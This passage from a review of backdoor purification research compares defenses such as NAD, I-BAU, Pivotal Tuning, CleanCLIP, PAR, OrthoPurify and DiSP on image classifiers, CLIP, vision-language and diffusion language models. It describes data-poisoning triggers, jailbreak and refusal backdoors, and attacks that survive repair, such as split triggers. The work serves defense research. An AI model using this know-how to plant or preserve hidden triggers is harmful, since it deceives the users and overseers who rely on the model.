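In their survey, Abad and colleagues found 181 papers that propose a backdoor defense, published between 2018 and 2025 at four computer security conferences and five AI conferences. About three quarters appeared in 2023 or later. They added two papers from elsewhere, on fine-pruning and the detection method STRIP, because other papers often use these methods for comparison. They read each paper and recorded its datasets, networks, attacks, measures and assumptions.

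| What the paper does | Share of the 183 papers |
|---|---|
| Releases its code | About 80% |
| Tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Measures how well the attack hides | 5% (9 papers) |

Most papers use three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier.

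In their introduction, Abad and colleagues give 73% as the share of defenses tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they give it as the share tested *only* on those two. The first version is almost certainly right, because a paper that uses three datasets can't have used only those two. The introduction also says that defenses almost never face an adaptive attacker, which doesn't fit the count of 58%. That count also treats weak and strong adaptive attacks the same.

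Most papers don't discuss what the defense does to a model without a backdoor, though for a user whose checkpoint was already clean, the accuracy lost in that case is the only loss that matters. More papers have covered this in recent years, but Abad and colleagues describe some of the reporting as vague.

These counts describe researchers' habits and can't show which defenses work. They also cover detection and training-time defenses, so the percentages for purification alone could be quite different. The survey includes only nine conferences, so it leaves out FT-SAM, one of the stronger methods in several comparisons above, which appeared at a computer-vision conference outside that set.

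### NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses that had working public code against five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single pattern computed to fool the network. They used four networks and three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In total, 2,798 runs finished successfully.

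Few of the 16 defenses are purification methods. Of these, only NAD and I-BAU have results on both the small datasets and ImageNet-1K. The researchers used Neural Cleanse only to detect backdoors. They also class AIBD as a defense for finished models, but it was too slow for ImageNet-1K.

On MNIST, NAD kept accuracy between about 92% and 99% and left ASR between about 10% and 18%. An ASR near 10% may mean the backdoor was completely removed, if the test included target-class images. NAD was also among the best defenses on CIFAR-100, where I-BAU already cut the accuracy of never-poisoned models roughly in half.

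The next table shows ImageNet-1K results for Metasift and the four methods that work on a finished model. BadExpert and Scale-Up screen inputs and don't repair the model. All figures are averages over networks and, where there was an attack, over attacks.

| Defense | CIFAR-100, no attack: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, no attack: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 5% poisoned: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 5% poisoned: ASR |
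|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% | – | – |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% | 87.1% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

NAD left the networks at 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. I-BAU did barely better. Both methods did just as much damage to models with no backdoor, so a strong attack can't explain the low accuracy.

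NAD's 50% ASR looks more like the result of training that broke down than of a repair that removed too much. A network guessing at random would put about 0.1% of triggered images in the target class. NAD's ASR also averaged 50% at three of the other four poisoning rates, including zero, and 42.9% (three sevenths) at the remaining one. These averages would arise if each damaged network gave every image the same label, so that each run scored either 0% or 100%.

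Metasift was the only method with both high accuracy and low ASR on ImageNet-1K, and its average ASR stayed at or below 1.4% even with 20% of the training data poisoned. But it needs the suspect training data, so someone who has only a checkpoint can't use it. The other five defenses with ImageNet-1K results also need the training data or control over training, and on poisoned data none of them kept average accuracy above 33%.

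Metasift's success is also hard to interpret because its models were only about 12% accurate on CIFAR-100. A method that scales well should not do so much worse on the smaller dataset. The networks may have started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, in which case a small clean subset could keep them accurate on ImageNet-1K but would not be enough to teach them CIFAR-100's classes.

The ImageNet-1K test was also limited to fairly easy attacks. Without a defense, BadNets averaged 81% ASR across the four networks, Blended 88% and WaNet 54%, while AdvDoor and Narcissus never exceeded 2%. Narcissus can poison only the target class, and one class in a thousand was too little for the attack to work. The results therefore don't show how any defense handles a clean-label attack at this scale.

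### Whether better settings prevent the collapse

The strongest reason to doubt these results is that Abad and colleagues ran every defense at its default settings, which may suit much smaller datasets. A learning rate that works on CIFAR-10 could easily ruin an ImageNet network.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, tuned NAD and three other existing defenses for ImageNet-1K before testing them on ResNet-18. Because a defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, the defender uses the trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor in their own model and measures ASR with that known trigger. They then search a grid of settings for the one that lowers ASR most without reducing accuracy by more than 2 points. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated the search for each dataset, network and amount of clean data, then kept the settings fixed against every attack.

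They also proposed a defense of their own, based on a technique called Pivotal Tuning. It copies the victim and trains the copy on clean images to minimize

$$\ell+\lambda_S\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(C_i-C_j,\ \hat C_i-\hat C_j\big)+\cos\big(\hat C_i,\hat C_j\big)\Big]+\lambda_P\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $C_i$ is the victim's average feature vector for class $i$, and $\hat C_i$ is the copy's. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the middle term pushes the copy to arrange its classes differently from the victim. The last term keeps the copy's weights $\theta$ close to the victim's weights $\theta_0$. The idea is that someone who only poisons data can't control how the weights encode the backdoor, so a clean model probably exists with weights close to $\theta_0$.

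The table gives residual ASR on ImageNet-1K with a clean-data budget of 2.5%, or roughly 30,000 images. A-Blend and A-Patch are adaptive versions of a blended trigger and a patch trigger, and Adv is a clean-label attack with a computed trigger. The third column adds weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before defense | Fine-tuning with weight decay | Fine-pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | Pivotal Tuning |
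|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 23% | 93% | 71% | 77% | 4% |
| A-Blend | 56% | 3% | 79% | 36% | 50% | 5% |
| A-Patch | 75% | 24% | 99% | 86% | 33% | 3% |
| Adv | 46% | 2% | 40% | 14% | 23% | 2% |
| Refool | 74% | 1% | 13% | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| WaNet | 20% | 2% | 17% | 4% | 8% | 1% |

Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped any defense that lost more than 2 points of clean accuracy, so NAD can run on ImageNet-1K without destroying the network. Its 0.1% accuracy in the other experiment was probably due to that experiment's settings or code. Under the 2-point limit, though, NAD left the BadNets trigger working 71% of the time.

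NAD also failed on CIFAR-10 under the same rules, leaving BadNets with an attack success rate of 95% or more at every clean-data budget. The victim models there had 95% clean accuracy and only 50 poisoned training images, which may have made them harder to repair than the usual benchmark victims. Pivotal Tuning repaired models hit by any of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the clean data, but needed 2.5% on ImageNet-1K, where 1% left A-Patch with a 48% attack success rate.

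Plain fine-tuning with weight decay cut the success rate of four of the six attacks to 3% or less, and it beat fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse on every attack in the table. A paper that introduces a new defense for large images should therefore include a well-tuned version of this simple defense for comparison.

Each figure in the table comes from only one run. For A-Blend and A-Patch, ASR is higher after fine-pruning than before. Pruning has no obvious way to strengthen a backdoor, so the before and after figures may not be strictly comparable. Pivotal Tuning also keeps the repaired weights close to the victim model's, which Min and colleagues linked to backdoors that return quickly, so a relearning test would be especially useful.

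Lukas and Kerschbaum found two attacks that withstood their own defense, even with a 5% clean-data budget. The first splits the trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned training image, and uses several pieces together at test time. Its ASR stayed at 35% or more. The second requires control over training and stores the backdoor in a random subset of the weights. Its ASR stayed at 75% or more.

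The tuned settings also did little against Schneider and colleagues' universal backdoor. Schneider and colleagues took the settings from Lukas and Kerschbaum's study, which had tuned them against a BadNets trigger. To find how much clean data fine-tuning needed, they raised its learning rate and kept adding data. Removing the backdoor within the 2-point limit took about 40% of the training set (512,466 images), which is more trusted data than most people who download a model have.

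I-BAU's collapse is still unexplained, since neither of these studies tested it.

### An ImageNet test with twelve classes

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) appear to supply the missing result in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. They tested I-BAU, NAD and other defenses on a dataset they call ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 and 1% clean data. Average accuracy over seven attacks was 82.50% before the defense, 79.48% after I-BAU and 79.20% after NAD.

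However, the test set almost certainly had 12 classes, not 1,000. Every accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for an individual ImageNet attack is a whole number of 1,200ths, and every ASR is a whole number of 1,100ths. Twelve classes with 100 test images each would produce this pattern if the ASR excluded the 100 target-class images. The standard ImageNet-1K test, by comparison, uses 50,000 images. The result shows that I-BAU can handle large photographs without ruining the model, but not that it can handle a thousand classes.

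Even on this easier task, I-BAU was unreliable at removing backdoors. It reduced ASR to 0.73% on BadNets but left it at 90.36% on Blended. Its average ASR was 30.71%, compared with 5.96% for NAD. This test is very different from the one on which both methods failed, even though results tables may label both "ImageNet".

Yang and colleagues' own defense, LMR, works on the scores that a network gives each class before it picks an answer. It first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean images and takes the class that the copy then favors as the likely target, $c$. For clean images from other classes, it adds the penalty

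$$\max\big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the score for class $j$. The penalty is zero only when the target class trails the best other class by at least $m$, so a trigger has to raise the target's score much further to change the answer. LMR then removes the connections in the final classifier that changed most and fine-tunes the network briefly. It averaged 82.26% accuracy and 0.68% ASR on the 12 classes.

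### Vision transformers

Evidence on vision transformers is thinner. One reason, noted earlier, is that ANP and two other pruning methods can't run on ViT-B/16 at all.

Abad and colleagues found that many defenses did worse on ViT-B/16 than on the convolutional networks. On MNIST, several defenses that kept the convolutional networks accurate considerably reduced the transformer's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left a DenseNet-121 with about 7% ASR but a ViT-B/16 with about 51%. Without a defense, the two models had similar ASR, averaging 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16 over the five attacks. But Trap and Replace controls training from the start, so this gap is only indirect evidence about purification. NAD's good results on CIFAR-100 came from the three convolutional networks.

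Wu and colleagues included ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, in the BackdoorBench leaderboard. ViT-B/16 was more accurate than the benchmark's usual network, PreAct-ResNet18, on all four datasets, and ConvNeXt-tiny was more accurate on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 84.59% for ViT-B/16, 73.46% for ConvNeXt-tiny and 70.97% for PreAct-ResNet18.

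The analysis that accompanies the leaderboard gives little guidance on defending either network, though. The heat maps comparing defenses and the tests of each defense's sensitivity to its settings all use PreAct-ResNet18. Wu and colleagues compared networks directly only on how well attacks worked. At a 1% poisoning rate, Blended was about equally strong on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny, while BadNets was strongest on VGG19-BN. The benchmark's largest dataset is Tiny ImageNet, so even complete transformer results would not show how well defenses work on ImageNet-1K.

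Yang and colleagues also tested LMR on a pretrained ViT-Base model, again on 12 classes. Clean accuracy started at 94.33% and ASR at 99.82%. Plain fine-tuning reduced ASR only to 93.09%, while LMR reduced it to 0.91% and kept clean accuracy at 92.58%. This comparison favors LMR because they deliberately chose a learning rate too low for plain fine-tuning to work. The results for different margins are more useful. With the penalty on the target class but without the term that stabilizes the other classes, ASR was 83.82% at $m=1$ and 2.91% at $m=5$.

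The only tuned result for a transformer on the full ImageNet-1K task is less encouraging. Lukas and Kerschbaum backdoored CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. With 1% clean data, Pivotal Tuning couldn't remove most of the backdoors within the 2-point limit. Complete removal lowered clean accuracy by up to 8 points for many attacks, more than on ResNet-18.

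### Running time and failed runs

Running time is also a practical problem on large datasets, though few papers mention it. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time on completed runs alone. Counting preparation and failed attempts, the project used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet-1K runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. AIBD and two defenses that need the training data, PDB and Compatibility Clustering, did not finish within 10 hours.

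When some runs fail, the average of the remaining runs can be misleading. BadExpert's average accuracy on never-poisoned ImageNet-1K networks was 78.7%, about 9 points above the average with no defense. Screening inputs doesn't make a network better at classifying them, so BadExpert probably failed on some of the less accurate networks, leaving mainly the better ones in its average. NAD's three sevenths also suggests that some runs failed, because three working attacks on four networks should have produced 12 runs at each poisoning rate, not seven. Benchmarks should report the number of completed runs with every average.

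The number of classes can affect running time more than image size does. Schneider and colleagues took their ImageNet-1K settings for Neural Cleanse from Lukas and Kerschbaum. These settings allow 200 search steps per class, or 200,000 steps for all 1,000 classes, followed by 3,000 repair steps. Fine-tuning takes 5,000 steps in total. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the same search would take only 2,000 steps.

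Running time can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that some defenses ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones. Others ran more slowly, possibly because they keep searching or checking when nothing looks wrong. A time measured only on backdoored models could therefore mislead someone who plans to run a defense on every checkpoint they download.

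## Purification tests on image-text and vision-language models

An image-text encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP learns to turn each image and its caption into vectors that are close together. A vision-language model such as LLaVA passes an image encoder's output through a small connecting network, called an adapter, into a language model, which can then describe the image or answer questions about it.

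### Measuring attack success and clean performance

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so researchers measure its zero-shot accuracy by writing captions such as "a photo of a banana" for each of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes and checking whether each test image's embedding is closest to that of the caption for its true class. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images whose embeddings are closest to that of the attacker's caption. Some studies also test retrieval, where the model picks the five best captions for an image and the attack succeeds if the attacker's caption is among them.

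For models that write text, ASR is usually the share of triggered images for which the output contains the attacker's phrase. Researchers measure clean performance with question-answering scores or with CIDEr, which compares short word sequences in the model's caption with those in human-written captions for the same image. CIDEr isn't a percentage, and scores above 100 are common.

CIDEr depends heavily on writing style. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.6 on CIDEr as released. It scored at least 136 after fine-tuning on data that included captions from COCO, a standard photo collection, and about 1% poisoned examples, while its question-answering score fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The CIDEr gain evidently came from matching the style of COCO captions rather than from better image understanding. A defense that trains on such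 captions can raise CIDEr in the same way and hide damage to the model's other abilities.

### CleanCLIP and the pretraining objective

CleanCLIP, a method from 2023, fine-tunes a backdoored CLIP model on clean image-caption pairs. If $\phi(x)$ is an image's vector and $\psi(c)$ is a caption's, CLIP's ordinary loss on a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{\phi(x_n)\cdot\psi(c_n)}}{\sum_k e^{\phi(x_n)\cdot\psi(c_k)}}+\log\frac{e^{\phi(x_n)\cdot\psi(c_n)}}{\sum_k e^{\phi(x_k)\cdot\psi(c_n)}}\right]$$

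up to a scaling constant in the exponents. The loss is small when each image matches its own caption better than the others in the batch, and each caption matches its own image. CleanCLIP adds $\lambda$ times a similar loss that matches each image with a distorted copy of itself and each caption with an altered copy. The extra terms train the two encoders separately, which should weaken the link between a trigger in the image and the attacker's words.

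Verma and colleagues (2023) recount in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that, in the original tests, the ordinary loss alone changed neither ASR nor accuracy, and the extra terms alone lowered both. Combining the two reduced ASR to 5% or less without hurting accuracy.

Those tests covered only models pretrained with the ordinary loss. Some newer models also use the extra terms in pretraining because the terms improve accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained models both ways from scratch, on 3 million and 6 million pairs, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. They put a small noise patch on 0.05% of the images and changed the captions of those images to "banana", which gave every model an ASR above 99%. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs, trying up to 14 learning rates.

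| Pretraining loss | Training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy before | Best accuracy with ASR at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 million | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| Ordinary | 6 million | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| Ordinary plus extra terms | 3 million | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| Ordinary plus extra terms | 6 million | 23.86% | 13.05% |

CleanCLIP did not reduce the ordinary models' accuracy, but the larger model with the extra terms lost 45% of its accuracy. Even that is an optimistic estimate, because Verma and colleagues measured ASR after every pass and kept the most accurate model that met the limit, which a defender can't do without the trigger. This selection hardly matters for the ordinary model, since fine-tuning ended with high accuracy and low ASR. For the model with the extra terms, the best result came partway through fine-tuning, and further training could lower accuracy and raise ASR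 again.

CleanCLIP also depends on very clean data. With five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, the ordinary 6-million-pair model kept its accuracy but still had an ASR of 30% to 50%. The model with the extra terms had lost about 80% of its accuracy by the time its ASR fell to 5%.

The journal version (2025) reaches the same conclusion about pretraining, but the main experiment is narrow. It uses one kind of trigger and models that classify fewer than a quarter of ImageNet images correctly, and the two groups of models were trained with different batch sizes. It compares CleanCLIP only with CleanCLIP's component losses, so it doesn't show whether a method such as ANP or FT-SAM would have done better.

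### Testing OpenAI's CLIP with new triggers

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) used OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models, which are far more accurate. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning the models on about 400,000 image-text pairs, 0.5% of them poisoned, and gave each defense 250,000 clean pairs.

Researchers suspected that CleanCLIP works against noise triggers because its image distortions resemble noise, so they built triggers from colored stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked". When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions, it could remove a striped overlay but still failed against the text, which supports their explanation.

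Their own defense, PAR, doesn't depend on strong distortions. It moves the vectors away from those of the poisoned model, $\phi_P$ and $\psi_P$, while training on clean pairs:

$$\min\ L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(S_\phi\,\mathbf 1[S_\phi\le\tau]+S_\psi\,\mathbf 1[S_\psi\le\tau]\Big),\qquad S_\phi=\frac1N\sum_n\big\|\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\big\|^2$$

$S_\psi$ is the same distance for captions, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since every vector has length 1, $S_\phi$ equals 2 minus twice the average cosine between new and old vectors. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075. PAR therefore pushes the new vectors slightly past a right angle to the old ones, then relies on the ordinary loss to restore accuracy. FST similarly pushes a classifier's final-layer weights away from their original values.

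The table gives zero-shot accuracy and then ASR on ImageNet for CLIP with a ResNet-50.

| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 57.5%, 99.2% | 53.0%, 14.5% | 53.3%, 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 57.6%, 99.8% | 53.0%, 62.3% | 53.0%, 42.4% |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 57.7%, 99.4% | 53.4%, 19.5% | 53.6%, 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 57.6%, 95.6% | 53.1%, 61.8% | 53.5%, 0.1% |
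| Triangle overlay | 57.4%, 85.7% | 52.9%, 48.7% | 52.9%, 10.3% |
| Text overlay | 56.9%, 95.6% | 53.3%, 42.4% | 53.4%, 18.1% |
| WaNet | 57.7%, 99.2% | 52.9%, 0.0% | 54.4%, 0.0% |
| BadCLIP (trigger optimized against CLIP) | 58.6%, 98.8% | 53.8%, 40.1% | 53.4%, 30.4% |

PAR matched or beat CleanCLIP on ASR for every trigger, at nearly the same accuracy. The comparison is fairer than most because Singh and colleagues chose $\tau$ to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch, then kept it fixed for the other triggers. In their trade-off curves for the striped patch, raising $\lambda$ reduced CleanCLIP's accuracy but barely changed its ASR, while PAR removed the backdoor at a larger $\tau$ with a small further loss of accuracy. CleanCLIP's failure on this trigger therefore isn't just due to a poor choice of $\lambda$.

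The BadCLIP row is also useful because Singh and colleagues used a poisoned model from the researchers who designed that attack, so they created neither the trigger nor the victim model. PAR's lead in this test is fairly small, and the trigger still worked 30% of the time.

Whether a repaired model appears safe can depend on the task used to test it. With a vision transformer as CLIP's image encoder, PAR cut the triangle trigger's ASR from 99.7% to 15.9% on zero-shot classification, but ASR on retrieval was still 91.5% after PAR. Retrieval is easier for the attacker because any of five captions counts as a success, but a user who builds a search engine on CLIP would face the same test.

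PAR also worked with 250,000 synthetic images and captions. On the transformer with the striped patch, synthetic data reduced ASR to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real data, but zero-shot accuracy was also lower (50.0% compared with 54.4%). The same $\tau$ may simply act more strongly on synthetic images, rather than synthetic data being better at removing backdoors, because the trade-off curves for the two kinds of data were similar on the ResNet-50, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic data.

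Singh and colleagues tested no classifier defenses, arguing that such methods need poisoned data, add parameters that would change CLIP's vectors, or require a lot of clean data. That doesn't seem to rule out ANP or FT-SAM, which work on small classifiers with far fewer than 250,000 clean images. Testing them on CLIP looks feasible, though it would require replacing their class-label loss with CLIP's. Besides CleanCLIP, the only outside method tested was RoCLIP, which was designed for training from scratch. It lowered accuracy by about 10 points when adapted to fine-tuning, but this is little evidence of how well it works in its original use.

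### Removing hijacked directions from LLaVA

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* adapted classifier defenses. It fine-tuned the adapters of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 examples, 10% to 30% of them poisoned, so that a triggered image produced the phrase "you have been hacked lol". The victim models for its main tests were built in-house, following six published attacks.

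Their method, OrthoPurify, assumes that the defender has the original adapter weights $W_{\text{pre}}$, which are public. It works on each weight matrix as follows:

1. Subtract $W_{\text{pre}}$ from the suspect weights $W_{\text{bd}}$ to get the change $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}$.
2. Fine-tune $W_{\text{pre}}$ for eight steps on 64 clean examples and record that change too.
3. Find the ten main directions of each change by singular value decomposition, and compute the angles between the two sets.
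4. Collect the suspect directions that lie more than 50 degrees from the clean ones in a matrix $D$, and remove them:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,D D^{\top}$$

The idea is that backdoor training and clean training mostly move the weights in the same directions, and the few directions that differ carry the backdoor. A control experiment supports this. Removing the same number of directions at random left an average ASR between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, while removing the selected directions reduced it to zero.

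The table gives ASR and then CIDEr for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions. TrojVLM and VLOOD, which are attacks designed for vision-language models, insert the phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4%, 121.5 | 98.4%, 134.6 | 0.6%, 129.1 | 74.2%, 123.8 | 59.8%, 115.8 | 0%, 125.9 |
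| Blended | 97.9%, 130.0 | 93.2%, 137.2 | 86.9%, 128.9 | 86.0%, 122.0 | 51.8%, 122.2 | 0%, 131.8 |
| WaNet | 98.6%, 121.5 | 96.3%, 129.8 | 52.3%, 126.9 | 81.6%, 124.5 | 26.2%, 120.4 | 0%, 126.2 |
| SSBA | 98.4%, 126.7 | 83.6%, 135.9 | 17.0%, 129.8 | 8.8%, 125.8 | 2.9%, 116.1 | 0%, 125.1 |
| TrojVLM | 100%, 107.7 | 96.1%, 128.2 | 3.7%, 110.1 | 44.8%, 120.5 | 50.6%, 106.4 | 0%, 130.1 |
| VLOOD | 81.6%, 117.4 | 28.3%, 127.6 | 0.8%, 128.4 | 25.2%, 125.0 | 1.0%, 120.1 | 0%, 121.8 |

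OrthoPurify also reached 0% on Qwen3-VL and on question answering. Each figure comes from 512 test images, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Fine-pruning did better here than might be expected of an older defense. On LLaVA, it worked well against BadNets and poorly against Blended, as on small classifiers. On Qwen3-VL captioning, the order reversed, with ASR still at 96.9% for BadNets and 55.1% for Blended after fine-pruning. ANP did not change ASR at all on any of the six backdoored Qwen3-VL captioning models.

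These failures are hard to interpret because the researchers tuned only fine-pruning to each model, pruning as much as they could while keeping the clean score within 2.5% of its starting value. Fine-tuning used one learning rate throughout. On question answering with models backdoored by the Blended attack, fine-tuning left LLaVA with 98.1% ASR but cut Qwen3-VL's clean score from 83.6 to 8.7. The learning rate was apparently too low for LLaVA and far too high for Qwen3-VL.

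The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to fine-tune the clean original weights that the defender already holds on the fine-tuning baseline's 1,000 clean examples. This would leave no backdoor to remove and might give similar captions. OrthoPurify's advantage is that it needs very little data, since as few as eight clean examples brought ASR to zero in the four attacks tested.

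OrthoPurify's effect on clean performance is difficult to judge from CIDEr scores. It raised the CIDEr score of a never-poisoned LLaVA from 125.2 to 133.1, but removing part of what a clean model learned probably didn't improve its ability to interpret images, so a change in caption style seems more likely. On question answering, a never-poisoned LLaVA dropped from 71.0 to 66.9. The researchers describe the effect on clean models as negligible, but a 4-point loss matters to someone who purifies every model they download. Some of that loss could be chance in a test of this size.

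Mismatched clean data didn't weaken backdoor removal. The attack success rate fell to zero for both BadNets and TrojVLM, whether the clean data were photographs from another collection, COCO captions cut to about four words, or question-answer pairs. Clean performance varied more. The BadNets model's CIDEr score rose from 121.5 to 125.9 with matching data but fell to 111.8 with the other photographs. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the data source mainly affected accuracy.

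OrthoPurify also worked at very high poisoning rates. It reduced the ASR of BadNets to zero at every rate tested, from 10% to 100%. At 90%, CIDEr rose from 116.0 to 117.1 after purification. At 100%, the victim model was trained without clean examples and scored only 52.3, which OrthoPurify raised to 72.5. Rates below 10% were not tested and may be harder, since several defenses for small classifiers did worse at low poisoning rates.

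In another test, on a larger CLIP model with a BadNets backdoor, ASR fell from 95.3% to zero and ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 71%. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that fully cleaning CLIP could lower accuracy by up to 8 points, but their defender didn't have the original weights. When an attacker had backdoored only LLaVA's image encoder, OrthoPurify cut ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on clean images.

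### Self-purification of diffusion language models

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, February 2026) studies LLaDA-V and LaViDa, vision-language models that start from a fully masked answer and fill in the words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The defender in this study has the whole poisoned training set and controls training, so the method, DiSP, doesn't suit someone who has only a checkpoint.

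DiSP relies on the fact that these models can handle masked inputs. For each training image, it estimates how much the model's first prediction would change if it masked each piece of the image:

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the change from masking piece $i$, $J_i$ measures how the output scores respond to that piece, and $F$ converts the response into a change in the predicted probabilities. A trigger that controls the answer should score highly. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% of pieces for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa, has the backdoored model answer again, and fine-tunes it on the original images with the new answers.

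The table gives ASR with the trigger, a small black patch. Wan and colleagues built the victims themselves, training only the adapter.

| Model and attacker's goal | No defense | Pruning | Clean examples only | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refuse to answer | 98.5% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaDA-V, insert text | 92.5% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaDA-V, call a dog a boat | 94.5% | 39.0% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
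| LaViDa, refuse to answer | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| LaViDa, insert text | 93.5% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LaViDa, call a dog a boat | 90.0% | 92.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

Pruning usually failed, but Wan and colleagues tested only a crude version, which removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in both models. They didn't run fine-pruning or ANP. On LaViDa, pruning also raised the share of dog images without the trigger that the model called boats from 2% to 12%.

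The "clean examples only" column represents perfect filtering, where the defender removes every poisoned example and retrains. Its 95% ASR makes sense only if retraining continued from the backdoored weights, since a model trained from scratch on clean data would have no backdoor to learn. The column is therefore closer to ordinary fine-tuning. DiSP does better because it keeps the triggered images and corrects their answers. This resembles the "exact purification" that Min and colleagues used as an ideal, and it is possible here because the training set contains the attacker's real trigger. This may also explain why ASR stayed below 3% as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 50%.

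DiSP changed scores on MMMU, a broad exam with questions about images, by at most 2 points. MMMU avoids CIDEr's problem with style but isn't very sensitive to the image input. When Wan and colleagues masked the most influential 45% of each image, LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its score. A repair could therefore considerably damage a model's ability to use images without lowering its MMMU score much.

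### No shared benchmark for removal

These studies differ so much in what the defender has that their ASRs don't belong in one ranking.

| Method | Share of training data poisoned | What the defender has | Classifier defenses in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, in Verma and colleagues' tests | 0.05% | 100,000 clean pairs | None |
| PAR | 0.5% | 250,000 clean pairs | None |
| OrthoPurify | 10% to 30% | 64 clean examples and the original weights | Four, one tuned to each model |
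| DiSP | 20% or 40% | The full poisoned training set | Simple pruning, not retuned |

*BackdoorVLM* could supply shared backdoored models for comparing purification defenses. It covers 12 attacks and five attacker goals on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its developers acknowledge that it doesn't yet support systematic tests of backdoor removal.

Its results would still help in choosing which backdoored models to test defenses on. At about 1% poisoning, a small image patch never made LLaVA refuse to answer, while a Blended trigger did so 97.3% of the time. Jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, need a different baseline because LLaVA as released already complied with 35.6% of such requests without a trigger.

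Text triggers were more reliable than image triggers, working at least 97% of the time for four of the five goals. When an attacker trained a model on text and image triggers together, the text trigger alone usually worked almost as well as both. The purification tests above all use image triggers, so they don't cover text triggers, the kind that works best on these models.

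## Purification tests on language models

A backdoor in a language model can change a label, insert a fixed phrase or alter a whole answer. Each needs its own test of attack success. "Clean performance" can mean accuracy on one task or scores on general exams.

### Measuring attack success in text

For a text classifier, ASR has the same definition as for images. For models that write text, Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, define it as

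$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{x,k}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x\oplus k)}\big[J(y,x,k)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $k$ is the trigger and $y$ is the model's answer. $J$ is 1 if the answer shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula averages over answers as well as prompts because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

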